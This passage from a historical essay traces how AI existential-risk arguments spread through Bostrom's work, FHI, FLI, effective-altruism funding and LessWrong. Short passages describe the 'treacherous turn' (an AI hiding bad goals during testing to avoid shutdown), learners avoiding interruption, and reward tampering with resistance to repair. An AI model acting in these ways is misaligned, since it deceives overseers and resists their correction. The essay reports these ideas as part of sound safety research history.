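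Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher who worked with FHI, ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked 549 people when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 and 90% by 2075. On average, respondents gave about a 31% chance that the long-run outcome would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

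The choice of groups affected the answers. Seventy-two of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on human-level AI in Oxford, and they were the most worried. The group closest to mainstream computer science was the 100 most-cited authors in AI, of whom 29 replied. Those 29 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 8%, against 18% for all respondents. Even 8% is high for an outcome that could mean the end of humanity, and the estimate came from respected researchers in the field.

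A later survey led by Katja Grace, with several FHI researchers, answered much of the criticism about sampling. She and her colleagues contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Surveys like these are poor forecasts, as Sandberg concedes, because the respondents disagree widely and have no record of predicting such things. They are better evidence that some researchers in the field were worried.

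### *Superintelligence*

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014. He had circulated an early manuscript at FHI's AI conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind spoke. Bostrom restated the premises about intelligence and goals, then spent much of the book on what would follow if they were true.

He used a simple equation for speed, in which the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster, and if it rises steeply enough, progress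 slows down. Nobody knows how recalcitrance will behave, so the equation can't give a date. But sceptics can use it to say where they disagree, which was difficult when people spoke more loosely of an explosion.

The book's most influential idea about safety is probably the "treacherous turn". Bostrom pointed out that a weak AI with bad goals would have reason to behave well, because its makers would otherwise change it or shut it down. It would act on its real goals only once it was strong enough to succeed. Good behaviour in tests of a weak AI is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the AI is safe to release. But the argument can be used to explain away any good behaviour, so it can't guide engineers until they have some way of looking inside the system.

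Bostrom hedged more than his reputation suggests, warning in the preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong. The book is dense, with tables and long endnotes, but it sold surprisingly well. Sandberg calls it a *New York Times* bestseller, though the rank people usually cite is 17th on the newspaper's list of science books for August 2014. Scholars have since cited it thousands of times.

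Famous readers did more to promote Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* than its bestseller ranking did. At the beginning of August 2014, Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter, writing that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates said in January 2015 that he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned, and recommended the book that March. Sam Altman, then the 29-year-old head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the book "the best thing I've seen" on the topic in a blog post of 25 February 2015. In the same post he described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Advocates still quote that line, as in *Transcript of a presentation on catastrophic risks from AI*. Altman helped found OpenAI in December 2015.

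These endorsements don't show that the book changed anyone's mind. In June 2014, before the book came out, Musk had already said on television that he had invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on a possible danger. Bostrom gave him, and perhaps the others, a respectable text to cite.

Most people who came across Bostrom's case never read the book. Many of them read Tim Urban's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), a two-part essay on the popular blog Wait But Why. Urban opened the second part, published on 27 January, with a quotation from Bostrom, then explained Bostrom's distinction between a mind that is only faster than ours and one that is better. He wrote that a chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would still not understand that people had built a skyscraper, and that we might be equally unable to understand what a superintelligence does. He reported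 the Müller and Bostrom survey and replaced the paperclip machine with Turry, a robot arm that practises handwriting and ends up killing everyone. Urban had no academic standing, but he could cite an Oxford professor and a survey of experts to support his argument.

### The Hawking article, Puerto Rico and Musk's $10 million

Stephen Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the Nobel-winning physicist Frank Wilczek published a warning about AI in the spring of 2014, about two months before Bostrom's book. They used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine, to argue that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes, and named FHI, MIRI, CSER and the new Future of Life Institute. Press accounts often trace the public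 debate to Bostrom's book, as The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* does, but the earlier warning shows that this is too simple.

Hawking's name made the article news, but Russell's probably mattered more to computer scientists. They could dismiss a physicist or a philosopher as an outsider, but many of them had learned AI from Russell's textbook. He had also given the keynote at an AI conference that FHI hosted in Oxford in September 2013, so he already knew Bostrom's circle when he signed the article.

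The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had begun only in March 2014. Its five founders included Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing. According to a 2018 version of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*, volunteers ran FLI from the Boston area, and its advisers included Musk, Hawking, Russell, Wilczek and Bostrom.

From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI held a private conference in Puerto Rico that brought worried outsiders together with leading AI researchers from universities and companies. It then published an open letter that thousands of people eventually signed, including the founders of DeepMind. The letter was deliberately mild. The signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but they didn't mention extinction. Almost any engineer could agree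 with that, which helps explain why so many signed. It also means their signatures don't count as support for Bostrom's full argument.

On 15 January Musk gave FLI $10 million for AI safety research, which Ough calls the first major funding for such work. FLI received nearly 300 applications and in July awarded about $7 million to 37 teams. FHI researchers received $1.8 million of it, roughly a quarter, while MIRI received $250,000. The difference fits the idea that university affiliation helped, although the projects also differed in content and size.

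FHI's role in these events was substantial but mostly indirect. Sandberg says only that FHI "participated" in the Puerto Rico conference, and FLI issued the invitations, ran the meeting and distributed the money. But Tegmark had been writing with Bostrom since 2005, and Bostrom's book had been out for six months when the guests arrived. Daniel Dewey, an FHI researcher, worked with Russell and Tegmark to write the research agenda that accompanied the open letter. FHI seems to have supplied much of the case for taking AI risk seriously and some of the people, while FLI organized an event that mainstream researchers would attend.

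The rationalists can also claim some of the credit. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that grew out of the LessWrong community, runs workshops on clearer thinking. In 2016 one of its defenders argued that Musk gave the money because of the conference, and that FLI could hold the conference because its leaders had attended CFAR's workshops, which had also inspired many of its volunteers. This is plausible, since FLI had no paid staff and depended on volunteers. But the writer was defending CFAR's decision to concentrate on AI. Attending a workshop also doesn't show that FLI's leaders owed their later work to it, and Hawking and Russell certainly didn't sign because of CFAR.

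Official bodies then invited FHI staff to speak. Bostrom briefed the UN, and Sandberg lists eight staff members who were invited to present to the British parliament over the years. Ord and his FHI colleague Nick Beckstead had already written a chapter on existential risk for the government chief scientific adviser's annual report in 2014.

### Persuading the powerful and persuading the field

The developer Maciej Cegłowski saw the book's success with powerful people as the problem. In his 2016 talk on Idle Words, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", he gave prestige as his reason for discussing the scenario, since so many people believed it that "we have to take *them* seriously". He then argued that Bostrom's idea of intelligence was too vague to support the conclusion. He said that Hawking, though far cleverer than a cat, would have had trouble getting an unwilling one into a carrier.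 He also doubted that a mind complex enough to outwit humanity would stay devoted to something as simple as paperclips.

Defenders can answer the cat example fairly easily. Hawking's illness kept him from chasing a cat, but people in general control the lives of most cats. A machine with an internet connection could also pay or persuade others to act for it. The objection about simple goals is harder to dismiss, because the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and Cegłowski was asking whether anyone would build a brilliant paperclip machine. But a complicated goal could be just as dangerous as a simple one if it took no account of people.

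Many machine learning researchers ignored the book or thought it premature. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that if humanity were already planning to move to Mars, it would be sensible to ask what people would breathe there.

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, reported in *MIT Technology Review* that he had asked fellows of the field's main American society when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. He concluded that the experts didn't see a threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who joined FHI the next year, replied that he had asked about timing, not danger. Someone who expects superintelligence in 40 years may still think it dangerous,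 and Bostrom had never claimed that it was close. Russell and Dafoe were right about the logic, though Etzioni did show that few senior researchers felt any urgency.

Researchers at FHI also disagreed with one another. In 2019 one of them, Eric Drexler, argued that most useful AI needn't be a single agent pursuing goals in the world. Companies might instead build many limited services, each doing a defined task, and get most of the benefits with less of the danger. His report challenged the idea of one all-powerful machine that many readers had taken from *Superintelligence*.

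FHI's more practical answer to sceptics was to publish where they published. In a 2016 paper for an AI conference, FHI's Stuart Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau studied machines that learn from rewards. If an operator often interrupts such a machine, it may learn to avoid the interruptions because they reduce its reward. Armstrong and Orseau showed that some standard learning methods don't learn to do this and that others can be modified so that they don't. Unlike a billionaire's endorsement, the proof gave engineers something they could check without holding any view on superintelligence.

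Other critics object to the argument's academic standing itself. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, argues that transhumanists made their programme respectable by presenting it as the prevention of existential risk. Some people did belong to both camps, but Bostrom did little to disguise his transhumanism. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 account of his early career, and went on defending human enhancement under his own name. AlgorithmWatch makes a milder complaint in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but thinks superintelligence gets too much of it while existing systems already need governing.

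Philosophers now treat the argument as an ordinary subject of dispute. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey article for *Philosophy Compass*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review the reasons for thinking that AI systems might seek power and might obtain it. Others have published detailed papers arguing that the formal proofs of power-seeking do not establish what the argument needs. Academic standing has brought the argument this kind of scrutiny as well as respect, whereas Yudkowsky's essays had received very little such scrutiny.

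### Was Bostrom Yudkowsky's translator?

Some people regard Bostrom as the man who put Yudkowsky's ideas into academic English, and in at least one case he did. Yudkowsky invented "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle about a stranger who asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. However little you believe the stranger, the promised reward can always be large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile on average. In 2009 Bostrom published a short dialogue on the puzzle in the philosophy journal *Analysis*. He credited Yudkowsky, but the journalist Dylan Matthews later attributed the discussion to Bostrom. According to *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, Matthews would have found the real origin by following a link at the end of Bostrom's piece.

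*Superintelligence* also borrows from earlier work. Yudkowsky had used the term "optimisation power", the numerator in Bostrom's equation, on his blog in 2008. Sandberg remarked that FHI formalised discussions already under way, which could also be described as translating them.

But Bostrom wrote his first papers on superintelligence and existential risk before there was much of Yudkowsky's work for him to translate. Much of *Superintelligence* also came from other sources, including FHI's work on copying human brains into software and Bostrom's analysis of what happens when rival countries race to build the first superintelligence. Burden treats the two men as separate contributors, which seems right, since Bostrom translated some of Yudkowsky's ideas but also developed the larger case independently. He also did the work that Goertzel had said in 2010 was left to the reader. When Goertzel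 published a long review of the book in 2015, he still thought the fears were overdone, but this time he could respond to Bostrom's chapters.

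## How effective altruism made AI risk a funded priority

Musk's $10 million paid for a single programme of grants, and by the spring of 2016 he was putting his time and money into OpenAI instead. People who wanted to spend their careers on AI risk needed longer-term funding. Open Philanthropy provided it, although its leader, Holden Karnofsky, had earlier refused to recommend the field's oldest charity.

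### Three tests for a cause

Most donors pick a cause and then look for a good charity. Effective altruists try to compare the causes themselves, which they call cause prioritisation. A cause does well if the problem is large (scale), if few people are working on it (neglect) and if more work would make a real difference (tractability). 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, multiplies the three together:

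good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three fractions measure scale, tractability and neglect, in that order. Neglect matters because the first person to work on a problem usually achieves more than the thousandth. If the world spends $9 million a year on a problem, another million raises the total by 11%, compared with 0.1% if it spends $1 billion. If scale and tractability are equal, the million does over a hundred times as much good in the first case.

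Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post from May 2016, applies the tests to AI. On scale, he began with the chance of "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was fairly confident that the chance of this within 20 years was at least 10%, and very confident that it was at least 1%. Such AI could cause a global catastrophe through misuse, or by accident if it pursued a badly specified goal. He didn't think a catastrophic accident very likely, partly because he expected people to take precautions. But a small chance of a huge loss can still matter a lot, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people alive equals 8 million deaths on average. Longtermists also count future generations, which makes the figure far larger.

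In 2016, AI risk seemed neglected because many researchers were making AI more capable while only a few organisations studied the dangers. Most of those organisations had ties to effective altruism. With Musk busy at OpenAI, Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale who was concentrating on the problem.

Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been tractability. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, in which case research on the programs of 2016 might have no bearing on it. He changed his mind partly because he now thought it could come much sooner, and partly because researchers could name problems they could work on immediately. For example, a program that learns by collecting rewards might one day learn to tamper with the sensor that records them. It would then get a perfect score without doing anything useful, and would have an incentive to stop anyone from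 repairing the sensor. Karnofsky also thought that even if the early research came to nothing, it would train people who could work on the problem later.

Someone can accept this method and still reject the conclusion. A critic who thinks superintelligence is impossible, or very easy to control, will put the chance of catastrophe so low that its scale hardly matters. Tractability is probably easier to dispute, since nobody can measure progress against a disaster that hasn't happened. Some supporters argued in response that with stakes this high, even a minute chance of success was enough. This is the Pascal's mugging argument again, which Karnofsky never accepted.

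### The sceptic

By then, Karnofsky had known the argument for nine years. In 2007, when he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, he met Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, who later ran the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). People in their circle told him about Yudkowsky's views and pointed him to an essay in which Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good.

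Shulman was already reasoning much as effective altruists would later. In his 2007 post on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, he compared AI with vaccines and agricultural research and concluded that the stakes in AI were many orders of magnitude greater. He thought an AI disaster was much more likely than an asteroid strike. He also described his plan to raise his earning power so that he could give most of a large income to the problem. 80,000 Hours, founded four years later, made this idea well known as "earning to give".

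Karnofsky liked these people but didn't trust their judgement. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor.

Karnofsky gave his reasons at length in May 2012. He posted them only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see them there. His first objection was to the institute's central plan to work out how to give a superintelligent AI provably good goals. Even if the institute succeeded and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the proof, he thought switching the AI on would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

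Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who is free to ignore it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the answer itself. He thought that even a very intelligent program could remain a tool, and that a tool without goals would have no motive to deceive anyone. He also considered the institute badly run, with few achievements or endorsements, and suspected that donors would help its mission by withholding their money.

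The institute took this criticism well. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and agreed with the complaints about its past competence. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Yudkowsky admitted that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation. He conceded much less about tools, arguing that the mathematics of a safe tool is not much easier to get right than that of a safe agent. A systems administrator argued in the same discussion that once a program answers a question reliably, the natural next step is to let it act on the answer without asking. Programmers now let AI agents write and run code for them, so convenience has greatly weakened Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents.

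### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In September 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from sceptic to advocate, and he gave the details in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had accepted from the start that powerful AI was possible and that it wouldn't necessarily share human values. He had doubted the danger largely because hardly anyone with relevant expertise had endorsed the institute's view, as he would have expected them to if the danger were real. He reasoned that these experts probably knew of a strong objection that they hadn't bothered to write down, and he guessed that it was the difference between tools and agents.

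Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked in machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues mostly had no particular reason for dismissing the risk, but were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. The biggest change came with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found its message very similar to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, though clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised the book, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. He saw no AI researcher use his own argument that AI could be built as a tool rather than an agent. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference then persuaded him that researchers had no strong unstated objection.

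Karnofsky's story is unusually good evidence for the value of academic standing. He had been hearing much the same argument from Yudkowsky's circle for seven years and could see its basic logic, but he held back because qualified people didn't seem to take it seriously. The reception of Bostrom's book showed him that some of them did. Progress in machine learning also contributed, since new methods seemed to make agents easier to build than he had assumed.

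In 2016 he knew of nobody who had clearly put more thought into the problem than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI, and he praised Shulman's reasoning in particular. He also wrote that the attention AI risk had received was "significantly (though not exclusively)" due to people in the effective altruism community. He was crediting people he had known since 2007, before the movement had a name. He called them "pre-effective-altruists" and associated them mostly with the blog posts on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Other people would call many of them rationalists.

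So the largest funder got the idea from Yudkowsky's circle, and the confidence to act on it from the response to Bostrom and from a conference that neither man had organised. Karnofsky's account of how he changed his mind deserves some caution. By 2016 he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, and he admitted that this had influenced him, though he thought only slightly. But his posts from 2010 and 2012 confirm his original position, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how wrong he had been.

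He also worried that his staff were working in an "echo chamber", so they asked 35 AI researchers to talk with them, making a particular effort to find critics. Of the 25 who agreed, fewer were strong sceptics than the staff had expected. However, a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be very sceptical declined, so the exercise probably understated the disagreement.

### Following the money

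Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015 by adding money to the grant programme that Musk had started at the Future of Life Institute, and it made AI risk a major priority the next year. Most of its funds came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. No single series of funding figures covers the whole period. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* collects the earlier estimates. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy has been called since November 2025, gives the later ones in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

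| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9 million | All spending on AI safety, from every source |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Effective altruist spending, based on Open Philanthropy's grants |
| 2023 | about $46 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and building the field |
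| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | The same |

Part of the jump between 2023 and 2024 comes from a wider definition, but funding has grown on any definition. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical safety research alone at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Transformer reported $205 million since January 2024, much less than the totals in the table, probably because it counted a narrower set of grants. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It has also approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

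The effective altruism movement dominated donations to AI safety, but it never paid for all the work. In 2023 Open Philanthropy supplied nearly three-fifths of what the three main grant-makers gave. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn pays for, came second with about $30 million, followed by the much smaller Long-Term Future Fund. But *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* also estimates that AI companies spent about $32 million a year on their own safety teams. Open Philanthropy's share falls to just under a third when that spending, academic research and some new company grant schemes are included.

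For a few months in 2022, effective altruism seemed to have a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund that February. By August it had awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects, including $250,000 for a new survey of AI researchers' expectations. FTX went bankrupt in November and the fund closed. Many recipients of its later grants had to return the money, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund was too short-lived to explain much of the rise in awareness of AI risk, though its collapse badly damaged the movement's reputation.

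The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, still calls Coefficient Giving the biggest funder "by far". Its estimates suggest that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, could direct about $350 million to AI safety in 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, plans to give up to $100 million across all its causes. Counting only these funders and Tallinn's fund, Coefficient Giving would provide roughly two-thirds of the total. The calculation leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, whose spending on safety is hard to separate from its other giving.

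The bulletin also notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, all the big funders have been in the field for a long time. AI's fame since 2022 has not yet brought in much money from new funders. Early believers still provide most of the funding, which supports the movement's claim to have mattered.

Other parts of Open Philanthropy's claim go too far. Its CEO's letter credits it with having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015. MIRI and FHI already had safety researchers by then, and Musk, who was not acting for effective altruism, provided most of the money for the programme that Open Philanthropy joined. It would be fairer to say that Open Philanthropy turned a tiny field into one where people could expect to find a job.

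Success has also lowered AI risk's score on one of the three tests, neglect. Under the formula, an extra million dollars now counts for less than a hundredth as much on that test as it did in 2017. The case for further spending therefore depends on scale or tractability having risen, and Coefficient Giving argues that both have. Its leaders now think transformative AI may be only a few years away, and they say more capable models have made useful safety experiments easier to run.

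### Careers as well as cash

At first, people and projects were scarcer than money. In 2016 Karnofsky complained that few projects were ready for a grant and that his senior staff's time was more limited than his funds. Somebody had to persuade able people to work on the problem before funders could pay them.

80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a typical career, took on much of that job. It gives free career advice, applying the same three tests to causes and also considering what suits the individual. Risks from AI have been at or near the top of its list of pressing problems since 2016, so a student who came to the website for general career advice could leave with a reading list on AI alignment. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. Some effective altruists disliked the change, fearing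 that it would put off people who cared mainly about poverty or animals.

Grants and career advice reinforced each other. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to students connected with Stanford for a summer programme on AI safety. Their project became MATS, which began with five fellows and now trains around 100 at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. The figure doesn't show how many would have done so anyway, since MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants and presumably prefers committed ones.

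### What Dylan Matthews saw in 2015

Outsiders could be slow to notice how much the movement cared about AI. Dylan Matthews, a journalist who had written sympathetically about effective altruism, went to its EA Global conference in the summer of 2015 thinking the movement was mainly about mosquito nets and better conditions for hens. He found that most people there wanted to talk about AI. The main panel included Bostrom, Russell, Musk and Nate Soares of MIRI.

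Matthews wrote in Vox that he had left worried. He suggested that the computer scientists had persuaded one another that their own subject was the one that would save the world. He thought more AI research might bring the disaster closer. He also argued that nobody could tell whether a donation had a 1 in 10¹⁵ or a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of preventing extinction, so multiplying that chance by an astronomical number of future lives proved nothing.

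That last argument works against anyone who relies on tiny probabilities. A reply on the movement's online forum pointed out that Matthews had given no reason to think the chance was so small. Being unsure whether research will help is different from being nearly certain that it won't. It also compared AI safety with political campaigning. One volunteer has perhaps one chance in a few million of swinging an American presidential election, and nobody calls volunteering irrational for that reason alone.

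In 2026 Matthews wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. Karnofsky had made nearly the same mistake in 2012. Matthews now thinks such institutions are worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it. He also notes that several people he met at the conference went on to do important work, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic.

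Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, so he is no longer an outside judge. He admits only that he was wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would change the world, and the progress of AI since 2015 supports this. But that doesn't show that the movement's money has made AI safer. Some readers of his article agreed that he had been wrong about AI but doubted that the money had made it safer, arguing that companies would have done much of the same research anyway because customers want reliable products.

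### Did the concern come from outside?

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, argues that AI risk was on the movement's agenda from the very beginning. Gleiberman observed the movement online for four years and analyzed 4,836 texts. On this account, newcomers and the press heard about poverty, while the leaders and the most committed members discussed existential risk among themselves. Gleiberman rejects as a myth many journalists' explanation of what Matthews saw, which is that effective altruism began with global poverty and took up AI later, under the influence of Bostrom's ideas and Silicon Valley's money.

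The biographical evidence for this is strong. Toby Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004 and was at FHI when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, whose first logo Bostrom helped design. Jason Matheny, whom Ord credits with introducing him to the measures used to compare health charities, was promoting Bostrom's ideas about existential risk in 2006. Beckstead co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010 while working on the same ideas. In 2012 William MacAskill wrote that newcomers usually arrived caring about poverty or animals, and often became convinced later by arguments about existential risk.

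Gleiberman is less convincing on motive. The study presents work on poverty as a way to build credibility and recruit people for a different project. But MacAskill made his remark in public, and people can care about malaria and extinction at once. Gleiberman chose not to interview members, expecting guarded answers, and relied on their online posts, which may over-represent those who enjoyed arguing about the far future. The donations also fit poorly with the idea that the work on poverty was mainly for show. Members of Giving What We Can gave $22.7 million to charity in 2021, only about a tenth of it to longtermist causes. AI safety had received about 12% of everything Open Philanthropy had given, according to the estimates in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

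The two accounts mostly describe different parts of the movement. In Oxford, people close to Bostrom who were already concerned about AI risk helped to build effective altruism. The founders of GiveWell spent years unconvinced, which is much closer to the account of a late conversion. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, so most of the money came only after Karnofsky changed his mind.

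## What brought researchers into the field

80,000 Hours recruited people who were already looking for a worthwhile career, while others came to LessWrong for essays about thinking, or for a Harry Potter story, and joined the field after reading the argument about AI.

### The Sequences and the Harry Potter novel

Yudkowsky has said that he wrote the Sequences partly because people couldn't follow his arguments about AI until they had learned to notice some common mistakes in their own reasoning. So the site has posts about overconfidence alongside posts about artificial minds. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagined a machine that brings about whatever outcome its owner describes but understands nothing beyond the description. The owner asks it to get his mother far away from a burning building. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. Readers who have spent weeks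 on the difference between words and what people mean by them can take this as one more example, and so accept the fifth premise, that goals are hard to specify, without having to believe anything about superintelligence.

The novel works even more indirectly, because it hardly mentions AI. Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which is more than 600,000 words long, online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. His Harry has a scientist for a stepfather and tries to find out by experiment how magic works. Early on he gives Hermione a puzzle that psychologists have used since 1960. He tells her that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule, which she has to discover by proposing other sets of three. The rule is that the numbers must rise, but people usually try sets that fit a narrower first guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and hear "yes" each time. They seldom try 1, 2,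 50, which would show them that their guess was too narrow. Readers who enjoyed these lessons could find several hundred more on LessWrong.

In a 2023 census of LessWrong readers, which drew 558 responses, 28.5% of those who said how they had found the site named Eliezer Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Another 16.3% named Scott Alexander's blog, 11.1% named friends, and only 4% had come from an effective altruist website. The novel also came first, with 21.5%, among people who had arrived in the previous five years, well after its last chapter appeared. About 38% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences. Around 16% worked or studied in AI and another 41% elsewhere in computing, so the site was reaching people with the right skills for a technical field. Respondents were probably keener than the average visitor, since they had answered a very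 long questionnaire.

Meetups and workshops turned some readers into colleagues. Two-fifths of the census respondents had been to a LessWrong meetup. CFAR ran workshops lasting several days, and ran others with MIRI for computer scientists and possible researchers. Nate Soares, for example, was an engineer at Google when he discovered LessWrong. He went to a MIRI research workshop in December 2013, joined its staff a few months later and was running the organisation by 2015.

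It is harder to say how much the writing changed people's minds and how much it reached people who were ready to agree. The Sequences contain more than 300 essays, so anyone who finishes them probably already liked long abstract arguments. Some of those readers might have learned about AI risk later in some other way, but LessWrong brought them together years before universities taught the subject.

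### Jaan Tallinn

Yudkowsky's essays also attracted Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype and became rich when eBay bought it in 2005. Around 2009, while looking for his next project, Tallinn came across the essays and wrote to Yudkowsky. They met near San Francisco and talked for about four hours. Tallinn then gave MIRI $5,000 and later became one of its largest donors.

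Unlike Karnofsky, Tallinn didn't wait for qualified people to endorse the argument. He had spent his working life with software, which does what its programmers wrote even when they meant something else, and this may be why he felt able to judge the argument himself. He is probably the best evidence that Yudkowsky could persuade a capable outsider without help from a university.

Tallinn nevertheless spent some of his money to give the subject the academic standing that the essays lacked. In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge. Tallinn told Price he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price later said that the ride first drew him into the subject. They founded CSER at Cambridge with Martin Rees in 2012, and Tallinn provided some of its first funding. Two years later he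 helped found FLI.

Much of his giving now goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019. Several advisers each estimate how much good an applicant would do with its first dollars and with later ones, and a computer program turns their estimates into proposed grants. The fund has supported the team that runs LessWrong, so he has helped new readers find the Yudkowsky essays that persuaded him.

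Tallinn's case also shows why a head count is a poor way to judge a recruiting channel. He counts as one reader, but his fund is one of the field's largest. Yudkowsky deserves credit for interesting him in AI risk, but Price, Rees and FLI's other founders gave the institutes Tallinn co-founded most of their respectability.

### Open Philanthropy's survey

Individual stories can't show how common each route was. The best attempt to find out is a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. Its staff asked advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers seemed likely to do a great deal of good. As a test, they suggested that advisers consider whether, if someone were about to be barred from the field for ever, preventing it would be worth losing a $150,000 donation to the adviser's second-favourite organisation. The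 staff invited 242 people and paid $200 to each of the 217 (about 90%) who answered.

Most respondents worked on the long-run future or hoped to. They included people in biosecurity and people whose job was to build up effective altruism, so the results describe AI researchers only roughly. By Open Philanthropy's count, 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one.

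The staff measured influence in four ways, using some open questions and a list of 34 organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places:

- how often people named something among the four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do
- how many people mentioned it anywhere in their open answers
- how many "impact points" it earned when people rated the items on the list
- how often people chose it as one of their top three from the list

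For the impact points, "slightly helped" is worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10. The matching answers for things that had hindered someone are worth −1, −3 and −10. If a person gave two answers for the same item, the staff took the average, so "slightly hindered" together with "helped" comes to (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1. They then multiplied each rating by a weight, which was their advisers' rough guess at the value of that person's career. The share of an influence is:

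(sum of weight × rating for that influence) ÷ (sum of weight × rating for all influences)

One person who answers "helped a lot" therefore counts as much as ten people of equal weight who answer "slightly helped". A different scale could have changed the ranking. Weighting the answers moved OpenAI much higher in the ranking. Its employees tended to have high weights and to report that their employer had helped them.

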